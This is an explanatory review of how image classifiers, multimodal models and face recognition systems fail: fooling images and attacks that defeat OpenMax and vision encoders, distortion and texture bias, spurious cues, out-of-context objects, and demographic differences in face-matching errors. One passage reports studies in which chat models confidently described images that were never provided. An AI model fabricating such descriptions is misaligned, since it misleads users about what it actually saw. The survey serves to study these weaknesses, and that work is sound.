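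Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 80,000 images: the 50,000 validation photographs, 15,000 photographs from categories the network had never learned, and 15,000 fooling images from Nguyen's group. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than softmax alone. Softmax alone assigns every image to a known category, so it gets all 30,000 unfamiliar images wrong, and OpenMax's net gain over it was about a third of what a perfect detector could have achieved. OpenMax rejected fooling images well but often accepted unfamiliar objects that closely resembled a known category.

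"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" left adversarial images out of its experiment because the result would depend on which ones were chosen. It predicted that OpenMax would reject most images altered towards a very different class and miss those altered towards a similar one. In the paper's one illustrated case, OpenMax rejected an image of a hammerhead that the network had labelled a scuba diver.

An attacker who knows about OpenMax can alter an image to bring it closer to the averages OpenMax relies on. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tried this on GoogLeNet with eight photographs, two evolved patterns and two images of random noise. They altered each image towards every other class, making about 12,000 attempts for each kind of attack. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the 12 images.

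| Goal of the alteration | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| High score for the target, low scores for all others | 99.0% to 100% | 64.5% to 91.0% |
| Scores that match the target's average pattern | 95.0% to 100% | 94.7% to 100% |

OpenMax blocked some attacks that weren't designed to fool it, but gave almost no protection against those that were. These attacks needed only changes to the image as small as those that fool softmax. Boult, one of OpenMax's inventors, co-wrote the paper that criticised it.

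### The top probability as a warning sign

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (October 2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel tested using the highest softmax probability as a score. If the score was low, they flagged the input as likely misclassified or as unlike the training data.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. For detecting errors, AUROC compares correctly labelled images with wrongly labelled ones instead. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

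| Network trained on | What the detector has to flag | AUROC | Average top probability on those inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Its own errors | 97% | 86% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | Its own errors | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 97% | 77% |
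| CIFAR-100 | Its own errors | 87% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 88% | 77% |

The digit network labelled random noise as a digit with 91% confidence on average. That figure can't be read as the chance that an image shows a digit, since none of the noise images did. But the network usually labelled real digits with even higher confidence, so ranking images by confidence still separated most digits from noise.

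The vision tests used small images and at most 100 classes, and nobody had designed the inputs to get a high score. Fooling images are much harder to reject by their confidence scores. AlexNet's median confidence was slightly higher for the evolved patterns than for correctly labelled photographs, so a threshold high enough to reject half the patterns would reject more than half of the correct answers.

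### Detecting unfamiliar images in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so a lower figure is better. Standard tests, such as those in *AOE* (2026), separate "near" images, which resemble the training classes, from "far" ones, such as close-ups of textures.

The early improvements on the softmax score haven't held up well. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported that its method, ODIN, cut false positives from 34.7% to 4.3%. *RankOOD* (2025) gives much higher figures for the older methods on a harder set of photographs. These figures are evidently false positive rates, because the ones for far images would be worse than guessing if they were AUROC values.

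| Method | Near images accepted | Far images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| OpenMax | 63.5% | 33.1% |
| ODIN | 66.8% | 34.2% |

For near images, both successors did worse than the method they were meant to improve on. A method can also have a high AUROC and still produce many false positives. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an older method called Energy has an average AUROC of 88% with ImageNet as the familiar set, but accepts 57% of unfamiliar images as familiar.

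Some new detectors do much better on far out-of-distribution images. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 4.33% for a detector based on a multimodal language model. But none of these test sets contains images optimised to make the detector classify them as familiar.

Such images are still easy to make. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started with a blank image and changed a few pixels at a time, keeping the changes that raised the probability of a chosen class. Changing at most 2% of the pixels was enough to fool a vision transformer, a newer design than AlexNet.

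Softmax can't be the whole explanation, because a similar search works on systems that don't use it. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, attacked vision encoders, whose output other software uses to compare pictures with captions or with one another. They tried to make each nearly blank image match one of 1,000 targets. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the chosen target ranked first 94.1% of the time, after they changed about 440 of the image's 150,528 values. With DINOv3, an encoder trained only on images, the rate was 85.8%, after about 920 changes.

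OpenCLIP gave the dotted canvases a higher average similarity to the captions (0.33) than it gave real photographs (0.27). A search engine that ranks pictures by this measure could put a white square with a few coloured dots above a photograph of a spaniel. The images transferred poorly between OpenCLIP and DINOv3, so each one seems to depend on quirks of a particular encoder.

Even unoptimised noise can produce structure in a network's output. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports that DINOv2 and DINOv3, when given white noise, produced a strong spatial pattern that the noise didn't contain. The pattern was faint in the original DINO, so newer encoders aren't necessarily better in this respect.

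### Whether models that answer in words decline

Unlike AlexNet, a multimodal model can reply that a picture shows nothing recognisable. Researchers seem not to have published any tests of current chat models on fooling images, but they have tested how the models respond when a picture is missing, damaged or insufficient.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked AI models questions about images without supplying any. On average, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When given the kind of extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Their successors may behave differently.

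*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) partly contradicts this. It finds that under standard prompts, three leading models rarely abstain unless the image or text evidence is missing altogether. When the evidence is damaged or contradictory, they try to interpret it anyway. Differences in prompt wording may explain some of the disagreement about missing images, since extra instructions changed the results so much in Asadi's test.

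Whether a model refuses to answer without an image can also depend on the type of question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three open models never refused. A fourth, Gemma-4-31B, refused all 300 questions about whether views were consistent and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 about counting objects. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned an empty answer to 78.9% of questions without their image, but it also did so for 38.4% of questions with the image, so its empty answers aren't clear evidence of caution.

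*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) describes a test with images closer to fooling images. Researchers gradually added noise to photographs until almost nothing else remained, and multimodal models named fewer objects that weren't there as the noise increased. This is mildly encouraging, but plain noise lacks the features that make a fooling image work.

An operator also can't rely on the model's own probabilities to catch the remaining errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six pictures that three multimodal models all got wrong with a softmax confidence above 99%, for example by denying that a visible object was there. The researchers selected these cases, so the examples don't show how common such errors are, but a detector relying on the top probability would have accepted every one.

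## Object recognition errors without an attacker

Computed perturbations are unlikely to occur by chance, but cameras produce blurred and grainy pictures every day. Dodge and Karam made this point in April 2016 in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, and measured how much such pictures impair the networks' performance. Two other studies that year looked at a classifier that relied on the wrong cue, and at fragments of objects that people can only just recognise.

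### Blur, noise, contrast and compression

Dodge and Karam took 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs, ten from each class, and made copies distorted to several degrees. They ran the copies through four trained networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet, a version of AlexNet, and VGG-CNN-S, which resembles AlexNet but is more accurate.

| Distortion | Range tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Standard deviation of 1 to 9 | Large drop even at moderate levels |
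| Random noise | Standard deviation of 10 to 100 levels | Large drop, to below 20% on average at 90 levels |
| JPEG compression | Quality of 2 to 20, out of 100 | Little change until quality falls below 10 |
| JPEG2000 compression | Signal-to-noise ratio of 20 to 40 | Little change until the ratio falls below 30 |
| Low contrast | Blends with plain grey, in steps of 10% | Fairly small |

A larger standard deviation spreads the blur over a wider area. Blur can come from a badly focused lens, and it also imitates the loss of detail when an object is too small or too far from the camera. An operator can compress pictures quite heavily without losing much accuracy, but an out-of-focus camera is a serious problem.

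At a noise level of 90, Dodge and Karam wrote, people could still recognise the pictures easily. They didn't test this with viewers.

Some pictures are much more sensitive to distortion than average. One network correctly labelled a picture of a Persian cat, but called it a toy poodle after a blur with a standard deviation of 2, and a chow-chow after noise of about 7 levels. In VGG-16, blurring this picture caused very small changes in the first layer's responses, which grew into large changes by the last convolutional layer. Noise, however, activated many of the first layer's filters.

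The two deeper networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, lost accuracy more slowly under noise than the other two, and VGG-16 did best overall. But blur and noise reduced the accuracy of all four, so the weakness wasn't specific to one design.

### Distorted pictures and current models

As a remedy, Dodge and Karam suggested training networks on poor pictures as well as good ones, but warned that this might reduce accuracy on good pictures. Later training sets included poor pictures more or less by accident, because companies and researchers collected hundreds of millions of images from the web, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed.

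The usual test of how networks cope with distortions they have never seen is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults to ImageNet's validation photographs at five strengths. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that it no longer measures this for models trained on web images. They searched one collection of web images, LAION, for the names of the distortions and easily found similar pictures. A high score may therefore mean only that a model's training images included the distortion.

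Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures with matching colours, one breaks it into bent vertical lines, and one changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The others cover the object with shapes or stickers, or imitate a digital glitch. LAION-C scored about 70 against LAION on a standard measure of how much two image collections differ, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

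The researchers tested how well 58 models and 19 students sorted pictures into 16 broad groups such as "dog", "boat" and "tool". Each student did 600 trials on average, in a dark room, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and 2 seconds to answer. People had beaten the models in earlier, similar studies. Here the best models matched or beat the best person, though the test was difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024.

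So people no longer generally beat the best specialised models at recognising distorted pictures. The comparison favours the models in some ways. Many had extra training on ImageNet, the source of the test photographs, while the students had two warm-up rounds and a time limit. The researchers also chose some distortions because they are hard for people, and a different selection could have produced a different winner.

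People and models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares their errors under mild and severe distortion. Even two people agree on a wrong answer much less often under severe distortion than under mild distortion. So if a model and a person make different wrong guesses about a severely distorted picture, that is weak evidence of a fault specific to machines.

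*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that multimodal models also cope with many common distortions, so it concentrated on those that still affected them more, which were snow and several kinds of noise and blur. According to the overview in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a test with 14 distortions found only a weak correlation between a model's accuracy and its robustness.

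*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests 13 models under 19 distortions and keeps only questions on which distortion tends to change the models' predictions. This selection makes it easier to tell models apart, but it means the scores don't measure everyday error rates.

*DistortBench* (2026) tested 18 models on a related task, naming the distortion in a picture instead of the object. The best model was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 65.7% for the majority answer of a group of people. The human comparison used only 233 pictures, too few to tell whether the best model or people did better.

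### Texture and shape

Dodge and Karam guessed that blur does so much harm because it removes texture, which the networks might be using to identify objects. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks prefer texture to shape. They made pictures with the outline of one object and the texture of another, for example a cat's shape covered in elephant skin, and recorded which of the two a network named. The usual summary, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines it, is

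shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of pictures labelled by shape and N_texture the number labelled by texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70% to 80% of trials. People overwhelmingly choose the shape.

This fits the results on blur, since a network that identifies a cat by its fur loses most of the information it uses when the fur is blurred. Geirhos's group also trained networks on pictures repainted in other styles, which made texture a poor guide to the label. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that this training improved accuracy on distorted pictures but would probably not help against adversarial examples. Relying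 on texture is therefore a different weakness from relying on the non-robust features that an attacker exploits, although both involve patterns that people tend not to use.

The measure leaves out every picture for which the network names neither object. A network that names the shape in 60 of 1,000 pictures and the texture in 40 therefore gets a shape bias of 60%, the same as one that names them in 600 and 400, even though the first network fails to name either object in 900 pictures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also shows test pictures in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines of the second object, so a network that names this object may be using shape.

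*Visual Anagrams* describes a third fault. In the original pictures, the texture covers the background as well as the object. Removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had. The networks hadn't changed, so part of their apparent preference for texture came from the amount of texture in the pictures.

In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026), standard vision encoders still relied mainly on texture when tested on a set of small pictures with conflicting cues, while encoders that also learned from language relied more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models also lean towards shape, though the result varies a lot between kinds of object. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025)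 reports a similar shift from training modelled on how human sight develops. These results suggest that the preference for texture comes largely from how people train the networks and can change.

### A classifier that relied on snow

A network can also rely on something that isn't part of the object. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method for detecting this, called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works on any type of classifier.

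LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the picture with different patches greyed out, and records the probability that the classifier gives to the label for each copy. It then looks for a simple weighted sum that predicts these probabilities from the patches left visible:

find the g that minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), summed over the copies z

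Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy, z′ is the list of patches visible in it, and g(z′) is the prediction of the weighted sum. The factor π(z) gives more influence to copies close to the original picture. Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations, in practice by limiting the number of patches in the sum. The patches with the largest positive weights did most to produce the label.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 90% for a picture divided into three patches. Greying out the snow reduces this to 20%, greying out the head to 84%, and greying out the body to 86%. If the effects add up, each patch's weight is the drop in probability, which is 0.70 for the snow, 0.06 for the head and 0.04 for the body. Someone who sees only the snow highlighted can tell that the classifier has learned very little about wolves.

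Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to test whether people would notice the fault. They picked 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled 60 further pictures "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were right. In the other two, the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

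| Response | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and a second look alone might have helped some students. Snow was also an easy cue to spot. The researchers had set the classifier up to fail, so it is not evidence that networks in ordinary use mistake huskies for wolves.

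The same paper contains an unplanned example involving text. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" scored 94.0% on the standard test. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always under "Atheism". On websites about the two subjects, the classifier scored only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these accidental cues scored lower on the standard test (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%).

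Photograph collections can hide the same problem, because training and test pictures usually come from the same source and share its patterns, such as which objects appear in which surroundings. ObjectNet, a set of pictures taken in real-life settings, was an attempt to break these links. AIhub reports that it exposed a gap between models and people. The article quotes Jesse Cummings of MIT saying that standard datasets are "so skewed toward easy images" that they can't show whether the gap has closed.

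LIME's explanations are made of image patches, so they can't reveal a rule such as labelling every brownish picture "retro", which doesn't depend on any particular patch. Its weighted sums of patches also describe a classifier poorly if its output depends on complicated combinations of patches. LIME was slow too, needing about ten minutes to explain one answer from Google's Inception network.

### Objects in unexpected places

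A network that relies on surroundings should make mistakes when an object appears in an unusual place. In 2018 Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos pasted a picture of an elephant into a photograph of a living room and ran an object detector on the result. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, the detector sometimes labelled the elephant correctly, sometimes labelled it a sheep or a chair, and sometimes missed it. It also began to label a chair as a couch and to miss a cup or a row of books that it had detected before the elephant was added, even when the elephant was far from them.

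Tsotsos blamed the one-way flow of information through such networks. By the last layers, a feature anywhere in the picture can affect the answer for any object, and the network has no feedback that would let it take a second look, as a confused person would. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare networks with and without feedback. Funke and colleagues also give a reason for caution, since ResNet-50, an ordinary one-way network, learned to judge accurately whether two shapes are the same. Earlier researchers had concluded that feedback was probably important for that task.

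Newer models still have difficulty with unexpected objects. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) started with 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph, then kept the photographs but asked about different objects. For a baseball field, it replaced a question about a baseball bat with one about a vehicle, which was present but unexpected. For a field with a cow, it replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, which would have fitted the scene but wasn't there.

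Four models scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions, measured by F1, which penalises both missed objects and false reports. They all scored around 60 on the new questions, where guessing would score about 50. GPT-5 fell from 100 to 60.8. For instance, it missed a large train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

Fifty hand-picked questions are weak evidence of how often this happens. For a larger test, the researchers automated the selection and produced 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs. GPT-5 scored 78.6, and the best model, the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6. These questions are still harder than everyday ones, because the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in each picture and kept the smaller objects that it predicted would be absent. This may also have made the test slightly harder for GPT-5 than for the other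 models.

Using the surroundings can help a model recognise an object. People also recognise objects more easily in scenes that make sense, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) notes. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that a fitting scene helps models to identify an object and makes them less sensitive to noise over it, while an unsuitable scene distracts them. The problem arises when a model gives the scene too much weight even though the object is in plain view. A person with time to look would be unlikely to miss a train in an office, so models probably still lag behind people here, although *ORIC* gives no human score to measure the gap.

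### Fragments that people can only just recognise

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of pictures that people could still recognise. Their study, *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, is the one that Fortune reported in February.

Ullman and colleagues started with ten greyscale pictures, each of a different kind of object, and tested 3,553 pieces of them in all. From each piece they made five slightly reduced versions, by cropping it or lowering its resolution. If at least half of the viewers recognised a piece, the researchers tested its five reduced versions on new viewers. They called a piece a minimal recognisable configuration if people could recognise it but none of its five reduced versions. Each person saw only one piece of each picture, so nobody could be helped by having seen a larger piece, and could look at it for as long as they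 liked.

Recognition dropped sharply, by an average of 57 percentage points between a minimal piece and its least recognisable reduction. In examples from lecture slides published by CBMM, a research centre that helped fund the work, changes that look trivial cut recognition from 93% to 3% and from 88% to 14%.

The researchers then gave some of these pieces to computer models, including a deep convolutional network. The drop on these pieces averaged 0.71 for people, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.14 for the models. The models were also worse than people at recognising the minimal pieces. Ullman's group concluded that human vision uses features and processes "critical for recognition" that the models lacked. They suspected that the brain first forms a rough guess, then uses it to check the details of the picture.

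Funke and colleagues objected that the test was biased because human viewers had set the boundaries of the pieces. They repeated the search with a network called BagNet-33 in place of the people. The program kept cropping a picture or lowering its resolution as long as the network gave the correct label a probability above 50%. On Ullman's pictures, the network's average drop in probability was 0.99. For a picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops when they searched for minimal pieces by computer.

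The two kinds of drop aren't quite the same quantity, because the human figure is a share of people, who differ from one another, while BagNet's is a single network's probability, which softmax often pushes close to 0 or 1. BagNet's 0.99 therefore doesn't show that the network is more sensitive than people, though it does show that a sudden collapse isn't unique to human vision.

The 2016 result still shows that people and networks need different details, since each does badly on image pieces that are just sufficient for the other. Funke and colleagues point out that if the networks' failures proved that they lack something critical for recognition, people's failures would prove the same about people. The drop in recognition alone also can't show that the brain checks its guesses, because a one-way network produces a drop too.

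*What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?* (2021) used short clips of rowing. Human recognition fell by 0.63 when the researchers reduced the picture and by 0.68 when they reduced the movement, while a network's scores fell much less. The same caution applies here, because the clips were minimal for people, not for the network.

Experiments that control how much of a picture a network can combine give better evidence of a real difference. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, researchers trained networks on sketches, which have little texture, so that the networks had to learn how lines fit together. The networks learned some of these relations, but letting them combine information from areas larger than 47 by 47 pixels hardly improved their accuracy, so the features they needed covered at most 4% to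 5% of the picture. A convolutional network can therefore recognise a sketch without taking in much of its overall shape.

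## Face recognition errors without an attacker

A face recognition system can name the wrong person even when nobody is trying to mislead it. By the end of 2015, researchers had reported accuracies above 99% for 11 methods on the Labeled Faces in the Wild test, but the test is too small to reveal rare false matches. An algorithm that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 100,000 would probably make no such mistake on the test but several in a search of a million faces.

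### How false matches add up

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that a system accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of one person that it rejects.

A search compares one picture with every face in the gallery, so each extra face adds another chance of a false match. With a false match rate of one in 100,000, a search of one million faces returns 10 false matches on average (1,000,000 × 1/100,000). Even if the system also finds the right person, about ten of the eleven names it returns are wrong.

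Patrick Grother runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the formula for the chance that a search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns at least one false match:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that a search for someone who isn't in the gallery wrongly returns a match. It depends on the false match rate (FMR) and the number of people in the gallery. With an FMR of one in 100,000, the FPIR is about 1% for a gallery of 1,000 people and 99.995% for a gallery of a million. Keeping it at 1% for a million people would require an FMR of about one in 100 million.

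Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, although it warns that the rate is higher for twins, siblings and children under 13. The one-in-a-million rate is low enough for a phone, which has to recognise only its owner. At the same rate, searching for a face in a gallery of a million people would give a 63% chance of at least one false match.

Small galleries can also produce many false alarms if enough people walk past the camera. In Grother's example, a casino has a list of 500 known cheats and a system with a false match rate of one in a million. Each visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day produce five false alarms. If one real cheat came in each day and the system always caught them, five of its six alarms would be wrong. Grother also cites the US retailer Rite Aid. The Federal Trade Commission found that Rite Aid's system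 had generated thousands of false matches, and in 2023 banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

The formula applies only when a search amounts to N separate comparisons with the same error rate. Some algorithms search differently, and their false positive rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.

### MegaFace

*The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015), presented at a conference in 2016, measured how well algorithms find the right person among a large number of faces. The researchers collected just over a million photographs of about 690,000 people from the photo-sharing site Flickr. These people were the distractors, strangers the algorithm had to tell apart from the person it was looking for.

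For each test, the researchers added one photograph of a known person to the distractors and searched with another photograph of the same person. The algorithm succeeded if it ranked the added photograph first. The known people were 80 celebrities, with 50 photographs each, and the 82 people in FG-NET, a set of 975 photographs taken at different ages, in some cases more than 40 years apart.

The leading algorithms all scored above 95% on the celebrities with ten distractors, a test about as hard as identification on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The table shows how often they ranked the right face first among a million distractors.

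| System | Training photographs | Celebrities | People at different ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTechLAB, large model | 18.4 million | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| Google FaceNet | Over 500 million | 70.5% | 74.6% |
| Faceall, version with the higher celebrity score | 839,000 | 64.8% | 25.0% |
| BareBonesFR | 365,000 | 59.4% | 12.3% |
| NTechLAB, small model | 494,000 | 58.2% | 29.2% |
| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 33.7% | 15.8% |

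The large gallery revealed differences that the small one had not. Two simple methods that the researchers included for comparison did reasonably well on Labeled Faces in the Wild but scored below 10% with the large gallery.

More training data generally helped, but the amount wasn't the only factor. NTechLAB's large model, trained on less than a twenty-fifth as many photographs as FaceNet, slightly outperformed it on celebrities. FaceNet did far better than every other system at recognising people at different ages. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues suggest that the kind of training photographs may explain this gap, since pictures of celebrities don't necessarily show the same person at many ages.

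Algorithms did worse as the difference in a person's age between the two photographs grew, and they recognised adults better than people under 20. With 1,000 distractors (photographs of other people) in the gallery, most differences in head angle had little effect on accuracy, but with a million, accuracy depended strongly on how similar the two poses were.

The right person was always in the MegaFace gallery, so these percentages measure how often an algorithm fails to find someone who is there. They don't measure how often it would match a stranger when the right person is absent, which is the greater danger for people wrongly suspected of a crime.

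### What was known in 2016 about unequal error rates

In *Face Recognition Performance*, Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012) tested whether algorithms were equally accurate for different groups. They used six algorithms: three commercial ones, two that need no training and one that they could train themselves. They divided a large gallery by sex, by race or ethnicity (Black, White and Hispanic) and by age (18 to 30, 30 to 50 and 50 to 70), and measured accuracy within each group.

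The commercial and untrained algorithms were consistently less accurate on women, Black people and the youngest adults. Training the remaining algorithm only on one racial or age group improved its accuracy on that group, which suggests that the choice of training pictures was part of the cause. Several groups, including Klare and colleagues, suggested make-up as a cause of the difference between men and women, but in a later analysis of one dataset it played at most a minor role.

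O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues noted in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* that formal evaluations didn't usually consider how diverse a population was.

Police were already using the technology widely. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, October 2016) reported the results of a year-long investigation at Georgetown Law, based on over 100 public records requests and dozens of interviews. According to Georgetown Law's *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (2016), police networks held the faces of more than 117 million American adults, and one in four law enforcement agencies could use face recognition, with almost no regulation. Many of these adults had never been arrested. The investigation cited a government finding that 16 states let the FBI search the driving licence and identity photographs of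 close to 64 million people.

Garvie and colleagues found that no independent body regularly tested for racial differences in error rates, and that two major vendors said they didn't either. They argued that police face recognition would affect African Americans disproportionately, because it might be less accurate on them and because high arrest rates put more of them in mugshot databases.

This harm was inferred, because the 2012 study had measured accuracy on sets of photographs and not how often police question or arrest the wrong person. Lower accuracy for one group can mean that an algorithm misses more true matches, and so fails to identify people who are in the gallery, or that it makes more false matches, and so points to people who have nothing to do with the search. The inference was reasonable enough to justify an investigation, and EFF, a digital rights group, published a call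 for officials to examine whether police use had harmed communities of colour more than others.

### NIST's 2019 test

Much better measurements came three years later, when Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. The pictures were US police mugshots, photographs from applications for visas and immigration benefits, and pictures taken at the border. According to NIST, no earlier study had examined demographic differences in searches of a gallery.

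The researchers reported the two kinds of error separately, and the results were very different.

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The system matches two different people | The system fails to match two pictures of one person |
| Typical difference between groups | Ten to more than 100 times | Usually less than three times |
| Higher rates in good application photographs or mugshots | West and East African and East Asian people (application photographs); American Indian people, with raised rates for African American and Asian people (mugshots) | Asian and American Indian people (mugshots) |
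| Lower rates in the same pictures | Eastern Europeans (application photographs) | White and African American people (mugshots) |

In mugshots, African Americans had higher false positive rates but some of the lowest false negative rates. A single accuracy figure for the group would have hidden this difference. In the lower-quality border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates.

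Women had more false positives than men, although the difference was smaller than the one between races. Children and elderly people also had more false positives than middle-aged adults. Contrary to the usual pattern, some algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that how faces look doesn't make such differences unavoidable.

Most systems apply one threshold to everybody. Many academic studies instead compared false negatives at equal false positive rates, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. This hides the difference in false positives between groups, which is larger than the difference in false negatives, so Grother and colleagues measured both errors at a fixed threshold.

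They also objected to the way people cited two studies that had found poor results for Black women. Those studies tested software that classifies a face as male or female, not software that identifies people. A gender classifier assigns a single picture to a fixed category, while a recognition algorithm compares two pictures, so a high error rate in gender classification isn't evidence of a high error rate in recognition.

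The NIST report found differences between groups in most of the algorithms it tested, though some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from a technology think tank, emphasised that the most accurate identification algorithms had "undetectable" differences. But someone searched by an unknown system can't assume that it uses one of those algorithms.

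### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Searches are far more accurate now than when MegaFace appeared. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in February 2023 that an Idemia algorithm scored 99.88% in NIST's mugshot test, with a gallery of 12 million. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said in August that it ranked first in most scenarios of NIST's latest search test, and that its errors in one border test had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. This is the company's own summary, and a ranking doesn't show how many errors remain.

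These scores can't be compared directly with MegaFace's, which came from photographs taken in varied conditions. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present.

In a less formal demonstration from his 2026 talk, Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with later photographs. A picture taken ten years later, with his head turned 90 degrees, still brought up the portrait in first place with a high score. But other pictures failed, and for one of them only one algorithm found him, in 15th place. According to Grother, the remaining errors come mainly from very poor pictures, long gaps in time, children's faces and injuries.

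False non-matches are still a serious problem for people who were young when the first picture was taken. In a gallery of 1.6 million people, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the gallery picture showed them in their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later. It did best on people aged 30 to 60. Some other algorithms did much better on teenagers.

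NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, attributes many false non-matches to photography. Underexposure can hide a dark-skinned person's features, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people from an awkward angle. False matches occur mainly between similar faces, even in perfect pictures, so they are harder to fix with better cameras. Training data that under-represent a group can make an algorithm give that group's members higher similarity scores.

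The differences in false matches remain large for some algorithms. Grother gives extreme examples from one 2023 algorithm, made by Innovatrics, with a threshold meant to give a false match rate of about one in 33,000 overall. For pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about one in 16,000. For pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under it was one in 200, and for pairs of Nigerian women over 65 it was one in 72, more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

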